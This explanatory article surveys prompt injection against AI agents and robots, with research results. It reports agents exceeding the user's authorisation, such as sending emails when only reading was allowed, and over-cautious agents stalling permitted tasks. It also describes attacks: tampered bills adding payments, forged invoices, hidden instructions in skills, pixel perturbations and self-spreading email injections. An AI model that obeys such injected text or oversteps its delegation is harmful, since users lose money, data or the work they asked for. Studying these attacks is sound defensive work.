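# Prompt injection attacks that use an AI agent's surroundings to divert it from its instructions

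## How an AI agent receives instructions and information

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker places text where the model will read it, and the text makes the model act against the wishes of the people it serves. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that work in a loop. An agent chooses an action, such as searching a mailbox or making a payment, reads the result, and then chooses again. In doing so, it reads a lot of text that neither its developer nor its user wrote, including web pages, emails, files and the output of other programs. Anyone who can add text to one of these sources has a chance to steer the agent.

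### One turn of the loop

An AI assistant that handles email, for example, runs on a model that receives a system prompt before the user types anything. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the company that built the assistant. The company might explain whose mailbox it is, ask for short replies and forbid deleting anything without permission. The model also receives a list of tools, which are small programs it can call to do things like search the mailbox or send a message. The user then types a user prompt, which is a specific request, such as to answer the plumber's latest email and settle a time for the visit.

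The model can only produce text, so it starts with a tool call, a short structured string that names a tool and gives its inputs, here a search for messages from the plumber. Ordinary software around the model reads the string and runs the search. The result is an observation, the term for anything the agent reads from outside while working. The software adds it to the end of everything that came before and runs the model again on the whole text. The next tool call opens the newest message, another checks the calendar, and another sends the reply. When nothing remains to do, the model writes a closing answer to the user. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the same loop into six steps, two of them optional. Before a tool call, an agent may look things up in a reference database and may write out some reasoning.

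Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, put this in symbols. Write u for the user's request, a for an action and o for an observation. Before turn j the model receives the context

cⱼ = (system prompt, tool list, u, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aⱼ₋₁, oⱼ₋₁).

Someone who emails the user can change only one of the observations (the o's) in the formula. That can be enough to divert the agent, partly because an observation stays in the context for later turns. A sentence the agent read at the second step is still there when it picks an action at the ninth.

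### One sequence of tokens

Although that formula separates the parts with brackets and commas, the software joins them into one long string and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes each new token from all the earlier ones. To distinguish the parts, developers insert role markers, special tokens that label a stretch of text as coming from the system prompt, the user, the model itself or a tool. During training, the model learns from examples to respond differently to text under different markers. The markers have no other effect, and an attacker can try to imitate them.

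A conventional computer runs ordinary programs in a restricted processor mode, in which the hardware blocks access to the operating system's memory, whatever the program contains. A language model has no built-in equivalent. Wang and colleagues attribute prompt injection to this absence, because inputs that deserve very different levels of trust share one context and the model interprets them together as one continuous text.

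*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests how much role markers matter inside a model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only from the markers. The researchers then gave a short conversation about gardening to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The probe gave the model's own written reasoning an average probability of being reasoning of 85% with the correct markers, 83% with every marker removed, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text. In the last case, the probability of "user" was 2%. The result depended on the style of the writing and hardly at all on the label.

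The gardening example is only one chat, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. They also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, which succeeded 2% of the time where the probes registered least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where they registered most. A probe shows what a researcher can read from a model's activity, which the model itself may not use, but the link with attack success is good reason to take the readings seriously.

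### The intended order of authority

Developers intend the system prompt to take priority over the user, and the user over outside material. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, describes an initial prompt in which each item has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. From highest priority to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own output). Ye and colleagues describe the usual understanding of tool results, that the model should take them into account but never obey them. Model makers train their models to follow an order of this kind.

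The important trust boundary for an agent is therefore between the agent and the data it reads. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the user and the agent's own software as trusted and everything that tools return as untrusted, because an adversary may have written any hotel review or email, and the agent cannot tell from the text alone.

An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in emails and web pages, because it needs to follow some of them to do its task. Suppose a plumber's email asks the customer to reply with a postcode and pick one of two times. An assistant that ignored both requests would be useless. Dhouib and colleagues give the example of a website that sends a verification code with an instruction to enter it. An agent that is changing a password at the user's request has to follow that instruction. They found that models with earlier kinds of training against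 injection would stop at this step and ask the user for the code, even though they had been told to finish the job alone.

A rule closer to what users want would let outside material supply facts and steps for a task the user requested, but not add new goals. This rule is hard to apply because the agent has to judge whether a request in an email serves the task, and an attacker can write the email so that the request seems to.

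### From a translation trick to indirect injection

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was supposed to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to disregard the model's directions and produce something else, and the model complied, even when the prompt included a warning about such tricks. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, a careless program builds a database command by pasting a visitor's input into it, and the database runs any command text in that input. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately.

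Willison hoped the same fix would work for prompt injection, with one field for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had separate fields and that injection through the data field still worked. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that this separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models. Four days after coining the name "prompt injection", Willison (2022) had already written in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

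In these first cases, the attacker talked to the model directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could instead plant instructions in material that somebody else's model would later fetch. They called this indirect prompt injection. One of their targets was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. Hidden text in the page steered the conversation, and Bing Chat's filter let through instructions from the page that it blocked when a user typed them.

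The other main target was a mock assistant the researchers built, with tools to read and send email, read an address book and store notes. An email containing an injection could make the assistant send the same injection to the user's contacts, spreading like a computer worm. In another test, the assistant saved part of the attack in its notes and, after a reset, was compromised again when it read them.

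These demonstrations used prepared content, so they show what could happen but not how often. In tests with GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, Greshake and colleagues found that an injection hidden in a code comment was much less effective when they placed it within a larger application, an early sign that an injection's surroundings matter.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

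In direct injection, the user is the attacker and types hostile text to the model, usually to get round the system prompt. In indirect injection, the user is innocent and the hostile text is in an observation. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent's next action as a function of four inputs: the system prompt, the user's query, the history so far and the content fetched from outside. Direct injection alters the query, and indirect injection alters the fetched content. Research on agents has moved towards the indirect form. Of the 37 attack papers Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 dealt with it.

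*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines prompt injection for an application that joins an instruction s to some data x and returns the model's response f(s ⊕ x), where ⊕ joins two strings. The attacker alters x so that the application performs an injected task instead of the target task. The paper's example is a job applicant who adds a line to a résumé to sway an automatic screening program. "Instead of" suits a program that gives a single answer, but an agent can perform both tasks. It might confirm the plumber's visit and also forward private mail to a stranger, and the user who sees the confirmed visit may suspect nothing.

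Jailbreaking is often called prompt injection, but it means getting a model past the safety limits that its maker built in, for instance to obtain dangerous instructions. In a March 2024 entry in *Prompt injection*, a collected series of posts, Willison (2025) objected to this confusion and counted an attack as prompt injection only if an application joins trusted text to untrusted text. The distinction matters to anyone buying protection, because a detector trained on jailbreaks looks for forbidden subjects. It can miss a polite request to forward the latest sales figures, which is harmful only because of who wrote it and whose mailbox it reaches.

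Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so a user who overrides that prompt with an injection has also jailbroken the product.

### Attack success rate and utility

Researchers use two basic measures to describe an agent's behaviour under attack. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and researchers measure it both with and without an attack. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test environment that simulates an office, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack workspace. It pairs users' tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases, and a program checks the outcome afterwards, such as whether money was transferred.

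Suppose researchers give the email assistant 100 tasks in a clean mailbox and it completes 80, so its utility is 80%. They then plant an injection where the agent will encounter it during each task, and run all 100 again. In 15 runs the agent does what the attacker wanted, so the attack success rate is 15%. In 70 runs it does only the user's task, so utility under attack is 70%. In the other 15 it does neither. This calculation of utility under attack follows Debenedetti and colleagues, who count a user's task as done only if there are no adversarial side effects. Dhouib and colleagues consider only whether the user's task was done, so a run in which the agent did the user's task and the attacker's would count towards both utility under attack and attack success rate. Figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even when they have the same name.

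A low attack success rate means little without a measure of utility, because an assistant that never opens an email would have a success rate of zero. Ma and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested PIGuard, a filter meant to recognise injected text, on an agent running GPT-5.4-mini. Against a fixed set of attacks, the filter reduced the success rate from 6.9% to 0.0%, but it also reduced utility in the absence of any attack from 77.2% to 47.4%, a large loss for a seven-point reduction in attack success.

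Inaction can have the same effect without a filter. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default prompt, but in the logs it often put off financial actions that the user had not fully specified. The experimenters had to tell it to stop asking for clarification before they could learn much about its resistance. Incompetence can also protect an agent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that, among 2024 models, the more capable ones were easier to attack. They suggested that weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had diverted them.

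Utility by itself has the opposite fault, because testing an agent on a mailbox without hostile mail doesn't show how it would handle hostile mail. Even clean utility and attack success rate together can mislead. Ying and colleagues tested a detector named DataSentinel against seven kinds of direct injection. Clean utility was 89% and no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time, but utility under attack was also below 4% throughout, because the system ended the run whenever the detector fired. An attacker who only wanted to stop the work would have succeeded almost every time.

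The attack success rate also depends on which attacks the researchers tried. Ma and colleagues tested the PIGuard defence on an agent running the older GPT-4o-mini and measured a rate of 0.0% for fixed attacks and 28.0% for attacks that could adapt to the defence. The rate is also per attempt, and an agent that reads email all day may face many attempts. If each has a 1% chance of success and they are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

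## What counts as a context-aware prompt injection

In a context-aware prompt injection, an attacker guesses what an agent is working on and plants a request that seems to be part of the task. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack formally, starting from the kind of task that makes it possible.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

If a user tells an agent to send $500 to a particular account, the request contains everything the agent needs. If the user says "pay my latest electricity bill", the agent must open the bill to find out how much to pay and to whom, so the bill in effect determines part of the task. Weng and colleagues call the electricity task context-dependent because the correct next action depends on what the agent reads along the way.

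The idea of context-aware prompt injection comes from Wang and colleagues' survey of attacks and defences, which lists five types of context-dependent task and an attack suited to each.

| Type of task | What the agent does | What the attack changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | Calls a tool that the user has named | Which tool the agent calls |
| Parameter filling | Copies a detail, such as an account number, into a tool call | The detail |
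| Conditional decision | Follows an if–else rule that the user has set | The apparent facts, so that the agent takes the wrong branch |
| Calculation | Works something out, such as the lowest price, before acting | The reasoning, and so the result |
| Granted authority | Follows instructions in a file or message that the user has pointed to | The instructions |

Tool selection is a poor example of context-aware prompt injection, because when the user has named the tool, the agent doesn't need context to choose one. The best example is granted authority, where the user has asked the agent to follow instructions in a document. This is also the hardest case to protect, because the agent is supposed to follow what the document says.

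### The definition and the electricity bill

In the definition, q is the user's request and Cₜ = (c₁, …, cₜ) is everything the agent has observed before step t that could influence a later decision. Each c is a single item, not the whole context as in the earlier formula from *RAISED*. It might be a tool result, a retrieved document, a tool's description, a stored memory, a message from another agent or an installed skill (a packaged set of instructions for some kind of work). The policy π is the rule that turns the request and the context into an action, so the correct next action is

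aₜ = π(q, Cₜ).

The attacker picks an item cⱼ that matters to the task and adds a payload p to it, which gives c̃ⱼ = cⱼ ⊕ p. The other items stay as they were, and C̃ₜ is the context with the altered item in place. The attacker must have written p for the current task and aimed it at the decision that cⱼ is supposed to support. The attack succeeds when

ãₜ = π(q, C̃ₜ) ≢ aₜ,

where ≡ means that two actions are equivalent for the purposes of the task. Checking the account balance before paying a bill would presumably be equivalent to paying it straight away. Paying a stranger would not.

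Suppose the latest electricity bill is for $90. An attacker has tampered with it on its way to the agent, adding a note that asks for the same amount to be sent to another account as a service charge. The agent reads the bill and correctly pays the electricity company $90. It should then tell the user that the bill is paid. If it instead sends another $90 to the attacker's account, that action is not equivalent to the correct one, and the attack has succeeded.

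The note meets both conditions on p. It concerns a payment and sits in the document the agent reads to find out what to pay. Following it requires only the tool the task already uses. Weng and colleagues show how reusing that tool defeats ToolFilter, a defence that uses the user's request to predict which tools the agent will need and blocks the rest. Paying a bill requires the payment tool, so ToolFilter doesn't block the second transfer.

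The formula counts more outcomes as successes than the attack success rate in the same researchers' benchmark, which includes only runs where the payload achieves the attacker's goal. If the note makes the agent suspicious and it stops without paying anyone, the formula counts a success because the agent's action differs from the right one, even though the attacker has gained nothing. The formula also uses π for both the correct choice and what the agent actually does, so it cannot represent an agent that would have misread a clean bill anyway.

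Dhouib and colleagues avoid some of this by comparing whole runs instead of single actions. They aim to train a model that, with an injection present, is as likely to complete the user's task and as likely to carry out the attacker's goal as the original model is without one. This accounts for models that act differently from run to run and sometimes fail even without an injection. But it is a standard for defences and doesn't distinguish one kind of injection from another.

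### How close the fit has to be

Injections vary in how closely they are written for the current task. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies an injection together with the user's task and the system it attacks, because the same words can be harmless in one setting and hostile in another. For example, a document might contain an instruction to send the finished report to some address. An agent summarising the document should treat that instruction as content, but an agent whose user has told it to carry out the document's instructions should send the report.

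One of their nine dimensions is whether an injection is on-topic. If a user asks for a summary of an invoice, a planted instruction to understate the total is on-topic, while one to insert an advertisement is off-topic. The boundary depends on how narrowly one defines the task. Chang and colleagues treat booking a flight and booking a hotel as different topics, so a planted request to add a hotel to a flight booking would be off-topic, although many travellers would find the addition natural.

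The researchers also tested whether such distinctions affect results. They took 40 attacks on office tasks from the AgentDojo test environment, all of which had failed against an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna, and had another model rewrite them. Seven of the rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded. The rewrites fit the topic, but they also took effect only under a stated condition and changed the content of the agent's actions rather than which actions it took. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the increase came from fitting the topic. The researchers had also chosen GPT-5.6-Luna partly because it resisted all the original attacks, so the success rate could only stay at zero or rise.

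### Override injection and harmless distraction

An override injection openly tells the model to drop its instructions and asks for something unrelated, such as the computer's network address in the middle of a payment. It can meet the success condition by making the agent do the wrong thing, but it fails the requirement that the attacker write the payload for the task, because an attacker could paste the same text into any document. Mixed cases exist, because an attacker can combine an open override with a request about the bill. Robotics researchers use a related category, goal hijacking injection, for plausible instructions that refer to a robot's sensor data and contradict its goal.

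An agent's surroundings can also distract it from its goal when nobody is attacking it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Caution for the Environment* with 1,198 screenshots, each paired with a user's goal. Each screenshot showed a shopping site with a pop-up box, search results, product recommendations or a chat window. It also contained something that suggested a different action, such as a coupon offer or an invented product. Ten models that can read images each chose one next action per screenshot, and the researchers scored each action as faithful to the goal, distracted or invalid.

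Averaged over the four settings, GPT-4o followed the distraction 9% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% and GLM-4v, from the Chinese company Zhipu, 28%. SeeClick, a model specialised for operating screens, had the lowest rate at 7%, but 47% of its actions were invalid, which probably explains part of that low rate. Making the screen easier to understand did not reliably help. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a written list of the available actions, its distraction rate on pop-ups rose from 7% to 26%. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and current agents may behave differently.

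A distracted click and a hijacked one both satisfy ãₜ ≢ aₜ, but in the distracted case no adversary wrote the content to exploit the user's task. The label "harmless" is questionable for some of the material, however, because the search pages included fabricated results, and a real site that showed them might well be trying to mislead.

The same study also tested pop-ups tailored to the user's task. A simulated attacker had access to the user's goal and could reword the pop-up's "accept" button to suit both that goal and the pop-up's own offer. GPT-4o's distraction rate rose from 5% to 39%. The test covered only eight goals, but the increase was large and came from wording alone.

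### Altered pixels and false data

*EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) describes another attack, on agents that read web pages as screenshots. Someone who controls a page changes its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, which makes the agent take an action the attacker chose, such as clicking on a particular spot. To find the right changes, the attacker needs access to the model's parameters, which is realistic for models whose makers publish them. With Google's Gemma 3, the attack's success rate was 91 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier attack in the comparison.

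The pixel attack differs from the note on the electricity bill because the altered pixels contain no claim or request for the agent to weigh. The note gives a false reason for a payment, which a careful reader could question. Careful reading would not expose the pixel attack, which exploits the way the model turns an image into numbers. The researchers still call it environmental prompt injection, and the attacker prepares for requests that visitors to the page are likely to make. The symbols could also describe it, with cⱼ as the picture and p as the change to its pixels.

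False data is harder to separate from context-aware injection. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to upload a payment report to a company's current server address. The agent reads a claim that this address is out of date and a recommendation to use another, although the original still works. Each of the 55 test cases gave the agent a way to check the false claim. Across 3,850 runs with 14 combinations of model and agent software, agents acted on the false claim 3,206 times, or 83%. This figure doesn't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary work, because the researchers' software built the cases around misleading evidence and used feedback from earlier runs to write later cases.

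*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from one false claim to a "fake world" of poisoned search results and invented references that support one another. The paper distinguishes attacks that give an agent false beliefs from structural traps that send it into endless loops.

*ARGUS* is inconsistent about whether false data counts as a context-aware injection. The abstract describes a hidden instruction, but the formula requires only a payload, which could be a wrong account number without any instruction. Two of the benchmark's eight attack types also rely on fabricated conditions or evidence. A narrower definition that requires an instruction has a practical advantage, because instructions and false data need different defenses. An agent might learn to be suspicious of a note that adds a second payment, but it can catch a wrong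 account number only by comparing the bill with another source.

The formula also assumes that an honest original exists. In cⱼ ⊕ p, the attacker adds something to a genuine bill. If the attacker forges the entire bill, there is no clean cⱼ and therefore no clear aₜ for comparison. Weng and colleagues encountered this when testing their own defence against attackers who knew how it worked. A forged invoice made the attacker's account the only one on record, so the payment followed from the available evidence. They attribute the failure to the forged document, whose authenticity their defence does not check.

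### A rival definition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, object to definitions that would count every outside instruction as an attack. A recipe that says to bake something at 350°F contains an instruction from a stranger, and an agent helping someone cook should follow it. They define indirect prompt injection by two conditions that must both hold:

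s ∉ S_auth and Hₐ = 0.

Here s is a source of the instruction that the agent followed, and S_auth is the set of sources the system has authenticated, such as the logged-in user. Hₐ is 1 if the action serves the user's objective and 0 otherwise. The recipe comes from an unauthenticated source, but baking serves the user's objective, so there is no injection. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) likewise argues that an agent's security depends on who gave a command and what task it serves, and that it cannot be judged from the content of the action alone.

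Siu and colleagues call Hₐ an oracle function, meaning that it stands for a correct judgement that real systems can only approximate. A context-aware injection is an attempt to make the system judge wrongly. The note on the electricity bill succeeds if the agent believes the service charge is part of the bill.

Even with perfect judgement, their definition of injection excludes a case that they call a security violation. In another of their examples, a recipe website tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment cards to use. They accept that the purchase serves the user's objective, but they call it a violation because only the user should choose the card. Under their definition, an action that serves the objective cannot be an attack. Their general formula for a secure action also permits the website's choice of card, because it allows an unauthenticated source whenever the action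 serves the objective. The formula of Weng and colleagues works better here, provided that "equivalent" covers which card the agent charges as well as what it buys.

### Four hard cases

#### A colleague's true approval

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. Suppose the user has asked the agent to process approved refunds. The agent should pay if the statement is true, but the same statement is an attack if the sender made it up to get money. The agent may be unable to tell from the email which is the case. An observer who knows the facts can use the definition to identify an attack, but the definition doesn't give the agent a way to do so.

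The user's delegation, meaning the actions the user has authorised, can settle some cases without that knowledge. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One version falsely claimed that the assistant already had authority to act, while the other made an ordinary request. When the user had authorised only reading, the assistant should have sent nothing in response to either version. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, sent an email in 54% of cases with the claim of authority and 50% without it. The claim made little difference here because the model already exceeded the user's authorisation about half the time without it.

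#### A shop's persuasive banner

A banner on a shopping site is meant to influence what visitors buy, so it fits a shopping task. If the user asked for the cheapest kettle and the banner persuades the agent to buy a more expensive one, the agent has done the wrong thing. Whether this is an attack depends on whether the shop is an adversary, a term Weng and colleagues don't define. Ordinary advertising addressed to every customer seems different from text that a shop hides from people and writes for their agents, but the formula does not distinguish between them.

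If the user asked only for a good kettle, even the success condition gives no clear answer, because several purchases would be acceptable and a discount is relevant information. Siu and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent buying ingredients adds a frying pan because the recipe recommends the brand. They classify this as task drift rather than injection, since the agent received no outside command to buy the pan. The classification therefore depends heavily on phrasing. A recipe containing the instruction "order this pan" could cost the user the same amount but would count as an injection.

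#### A repository file addressed to coding agents

Many software projects contain a file that tells coding agents how to build and test the program. If the user asks an agent to follow that file, the agent is right to obey its instructions. Whether an instruction counts as an injection again depends on what the user delegated, but users seldom state the limits. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call an attack delegation exploitation when it adds commands beyond what the user implicitly meant to allow. Running the project's tests is presumably within those limits, and uploading the user's passwords is not. Reasonable users might disagree about requests between these two, such as installing an extra program.

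A file can carry an injection even when the user trusts its source. Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration in which an attacker added invisible instructions to a legitimate security skill. After the user had installed the skill as a trusted resource, Claude could read the instructions and act on them. The definition covers that case because someone altered a genuine item. It doesn't settle the case where a project's own maintainer openly includes an instruction that the user would dislike, such as sending usage statistics to the maintainer. That file is authentic, and the maintainer may have no hostile purpose.

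#### A website's request for a code

In the password example from Dhouib and colleagues, the website's request to enter a verification code comes from outside. Both definitions correctly classify it as legitimate, because following it completes the user's task and there is no adversary.

The answer changes if a fraudulent page asks for the same code, even if the wording is identical and the agent uses the same tool to type it. The answer depends on whether the code goes back to the service that issued it, so a test of equivalence has to include where the agent sends information.

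## Goal hijacking of robots controlled by language models

A language model that controls a robot works in the same loop as an email assistant, but its observations include camera images and distance readings, and its actions are movements. This makes it harder to recognise a harmful command from its wording, so filters built for chatbots work poorly on robots. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey of attacks and defences, that moving forward may be safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person.

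Researchers at the University of Western Australia tested commands of this kind, which they called goal hijacking injections, in two studies. Both studies used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has long since replaced, so their figures are not an estimate of how today's robots behave.

### The search for a red can

In *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) put a small simulated robot in a room with walls, footballs on the floor and a second robot that moved at random. The system prompt instructed GPT-4o to find a red can and approach it. On each turn, the model received a camera image, a map of nearby obstacles made from laser distance readings, a typed instruction from a human operator and the result of its last command. It replied with commands to move or turn. Before the robot moved, an ordinary program compared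 the planned distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle and returned unsafe commands to the model to revise.

The researchers then replaced some of the operator's instructions with hostile ones. An obvious malicious injection gives an openly harmful order, such as to drive until the robot hits a wall, while a goal hijacking injection sounds reasonable and refers to another source of data. The paper's example of goal hijacking tells the robot to turn aside if the target object appears in the camera image. Obeying this instruction prevents the robot from completing its task, which is to approach the object, though the same instruction would be sensible if the object were an obstacle.

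As a defence, the researchers added a sentence to the system prompt to warn the model that the human instruction might come from an attacker, and to tell it to analyse the instruction and prioritise its own task if the two conflicted. The defence also required the model to describe each input in its reply and state whether the instruction was an attack.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025) reported these tests again in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* and added others, including some on a physical robot. The first paper describes the collision check and the memory of the last command as part of the ordinary system, but in the second the undefended robot has neither. It is therefore uncertain how much of the improvement came from the added sentence.

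### The mission score

The researchers measured the robot's performance with a score they call the Mission Oriented Exploration Rate:

MOER = (1/N) Σⱼ (sⱼ / S_max) · tⱼ

N is the number of trials, sⱼ is the number of steps the robot took in trial j, and S_max is the maximum number of steps. The factor tⱼ is S_max/sⱼ if the robot reached the can, 0.6 if it ran out of time (100 seconds), and 0.3 if the trial ended in an interruption (a crash or a series of unsafe commands).

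Suppose the maximum is 20 steps and there are four trials. In the first, the robot reaches the can in 8 steps and scores (8/20) × (20/8) = 1, as it would for any other number of steps. In the second, it runs out of time after 20 steps and scores 0.6. In the third, it runs out of time after 15 steps and scores (15/20) × 0.6 = 0.45. In the fourth, it crashes after 10 steps and scores (10/20) × 0.3 = 0.15. The four scores add up to 2.2, so the mission score is 2.2/4 = 0.55.

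The researchers penalized interruptions more heavily because they considered them a more serious kind of failure. But the formula also gives a failed trial more credit the longer it lasts. A robot that wandered for all 20 steps in every trial without reaching the can would score 0.6, which is higher than the 0.5 the actual robot scored without any attack.

### Results with and without the defence

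The researchers varied the share of hostile instructions from 30% to 100% and averaged the results, giving more weight to tests with a higher share. Precision is the share of flagged instructions that were attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the model flagged.

| Attack | Defence | Precision | Recall | Mission score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious malicious injection | No | 0.856 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
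| Obvious malicious injection | Yes | 0.944 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Goal hijacking injection | No | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Goal hijacking injection | Yes | 0.908 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Without the defence, GPT-4o detected no goal hijacking injections. With it, the model was usually right when it flagged an attack, but it still missed about two thirds of attacks. Recall ranged from 0.13 to 0.54, depending on the share of hostile instructions.

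With the defence in place, the model resisted obvious attacks better than goal hijacking, even though it flagged about the same share of each. The mission score returned to its normal level under obvious attacks but stayed below half that level under goal hijacking. The model may have ignored many crude orders without flagging them as attacks, while still following plausible ones.

The published scores also allow a rough estimate of how often the robot reached the can. Zhang and colleagues recalculated each average with nine combinations of penalties. A completed trial always counts as 1, so with both penalties at zero the average would equal the share of completed trials. A straight line fitted to the nine scores for goal hijacking gives a value near zero at that point, with or without the defence. For obvious attacks, the same estimate rises from about zero to about 30% with the defence.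 The scores are rounded and the fit is imperfect, but they suggest that against goal hijacking the defence mainly changed how the robot failed, so that some trials ran out of time instead of ending in an interruption.

The physical tests used a Pioneer robot, with foam blocks as obstacles and a yellow recycling bin as the target. The defence raised the mission score from 0.25 to 0.32 under goal hijacking and from 0.36 to 0.50 under obvious attacks. It added about 1% to the response time in these tests. In simulation, it increased the response time under goal hijacking from 5.6 to 7.1 seconds, a noticeable delay for a robot working near moving obstacles.

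### Where the 30.8% comes from

Both papers summarise the benefit of the defence as an improvement of 30.8%. In the first paper, this is the average of two figures. One, 37.1%, is the average improvement in precision (51.9%), recall (28.1%) and F1 score (31.4%), which combines precision and recall. The other, 24.4%, is for performance. The researchers took the 99.9% improvement in the mission score, subtracted a 2.9% increase in the amount of text processed and a 23.9% increase in response time, and divided by three.

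The result combines the two kinds of attack, so near-complete recovery from obvious injections hides weak recovery from goal hijacking. It also gives precision and recall equal weight, although a robot that misses two thirds of attacks gains little from being right about the rest. It does not measure how many fewer attacks succeeded or how many more missions were completed.

Relative improvement is also undefined for goal hijacking, because the formula divides by the undefended detection score, which was zero. The researchers apparently averaged the absolute gain for goal hijacking with the relative gain for obvious attacks. If the rise in precision from 0 to 0.908 counts as 90.8%, its average with the 10.3% improvement for obvious attacks is 50.5%, close to the reported 51.9%. The same calculation for recall gives 27.5%, against a reported 28.1%.

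The second paper also reports an improvement of 325%, but this figure comes from a separate test of obvious attacks in four room layouts and does not measure goal hijacking. It too depends on very low starting values. In the layout with moving obstacles, detection rose from 0.02 to 0.44, a relative improvement of 2,100%.

### What the robot experiments can show

Both studies used direct injection for goal hijacking, with the hostile text arriving through the operator's typed instructions and only referring to what the camera would see. An attacker would need access to that channel, perhaps by impersonating the operator over an insecure connection. Being able to put up a sign in the room would not be enough. The studies therefore test whether a model notices a conflict between its assigned task and a new instruction, but not whether it gives too much authority to its surroundings.

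The arrangement also favoured the defence because the real goal was in the system prompt, so the model could distrust everything the operator typed and still know what to do. A household robot usually gets its task from the person speaking to it. If its system prompt warned it about that person, it might reject a genuine change of plan, such as a request to leave the can alone.

All the main results come from one model and one style of prompt. The researchers tried the smaller GPT-4o-mini but dropped it because it could not interpret the images and gave nearly the same answers in different rooms. The physical tests used a single fixed layout. Neither paper states how many trials each average is based on, so a reader cannot tell whether the rise from 0.25 to 0.32 is due to chance. The exact numbers are less certain than the basic observation that GPT-4o recognised some crude attacks without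 help and none of the plausible ones.

### The same message in the task and in the surroundings

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) compared hostile messages placed in the task description with hostile messages placed among the robot's observations, as if the robot had read a notice in the room. The experiments with the can had not made this comparison. GPT-4o-mini controlled the robots in a simulated kitchen. In the main task, a single robot had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. Without an attack, it succeeded in seven of ten runs. The researchers then tested each message five times in each position.

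One message reported a fault in the fridge and told the robot to put the food elsewhere. When the message was in the task description, the robot never tried to do so. When it appeared as an environmental alert, the robot tried in two of five runs (a rate of 0.40) and succeeded in one (0.20). News of a broken fridge may be more believable as a notice in the kitchen than as part of a request to use that fridge, but the difference is only two runs. The message still did harm in the task description, since the robot put nothing in the fridge in any of the ten runs across both placements.

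Other messages asked the robot to break two objects. When the message was a plain order, the robot completed 50% of the hostile actions if the order was in the task description and 20% if it was among the observations. When the message resembled a kitchen hygiene notice, the robot completed 60% with the notice in the task description and 70% with it among the observations. In this small sample, disguising the message removed the advantage of placing it in the more trusted task description.

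Longer goals usually failed when they came through the observations. For the three kinds of message that the researchers tested with both goals, the average share of completed actions fell from 0.63 for the two-step goal to 0.15 for a four-step sequence. When the messages were in the task description, it fell only from 0.57 to 0.45. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest that the planning component read the task description but not the observations, so nothing kept the longer sequence going. Their later experiments cast doubt on this explanation, because the planning component did read one robot's altered observations and added hostile steps to the shared plan in three of five runs.

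Damage could also outlast the attack. In another task, the robot had to put away a plate, a mug and a bowl, and the attacker wanted the mug broken. The robot broke it in 19 of 20 runs, always before trying to put it away, so it could no longer complete the task even when it returned to work.

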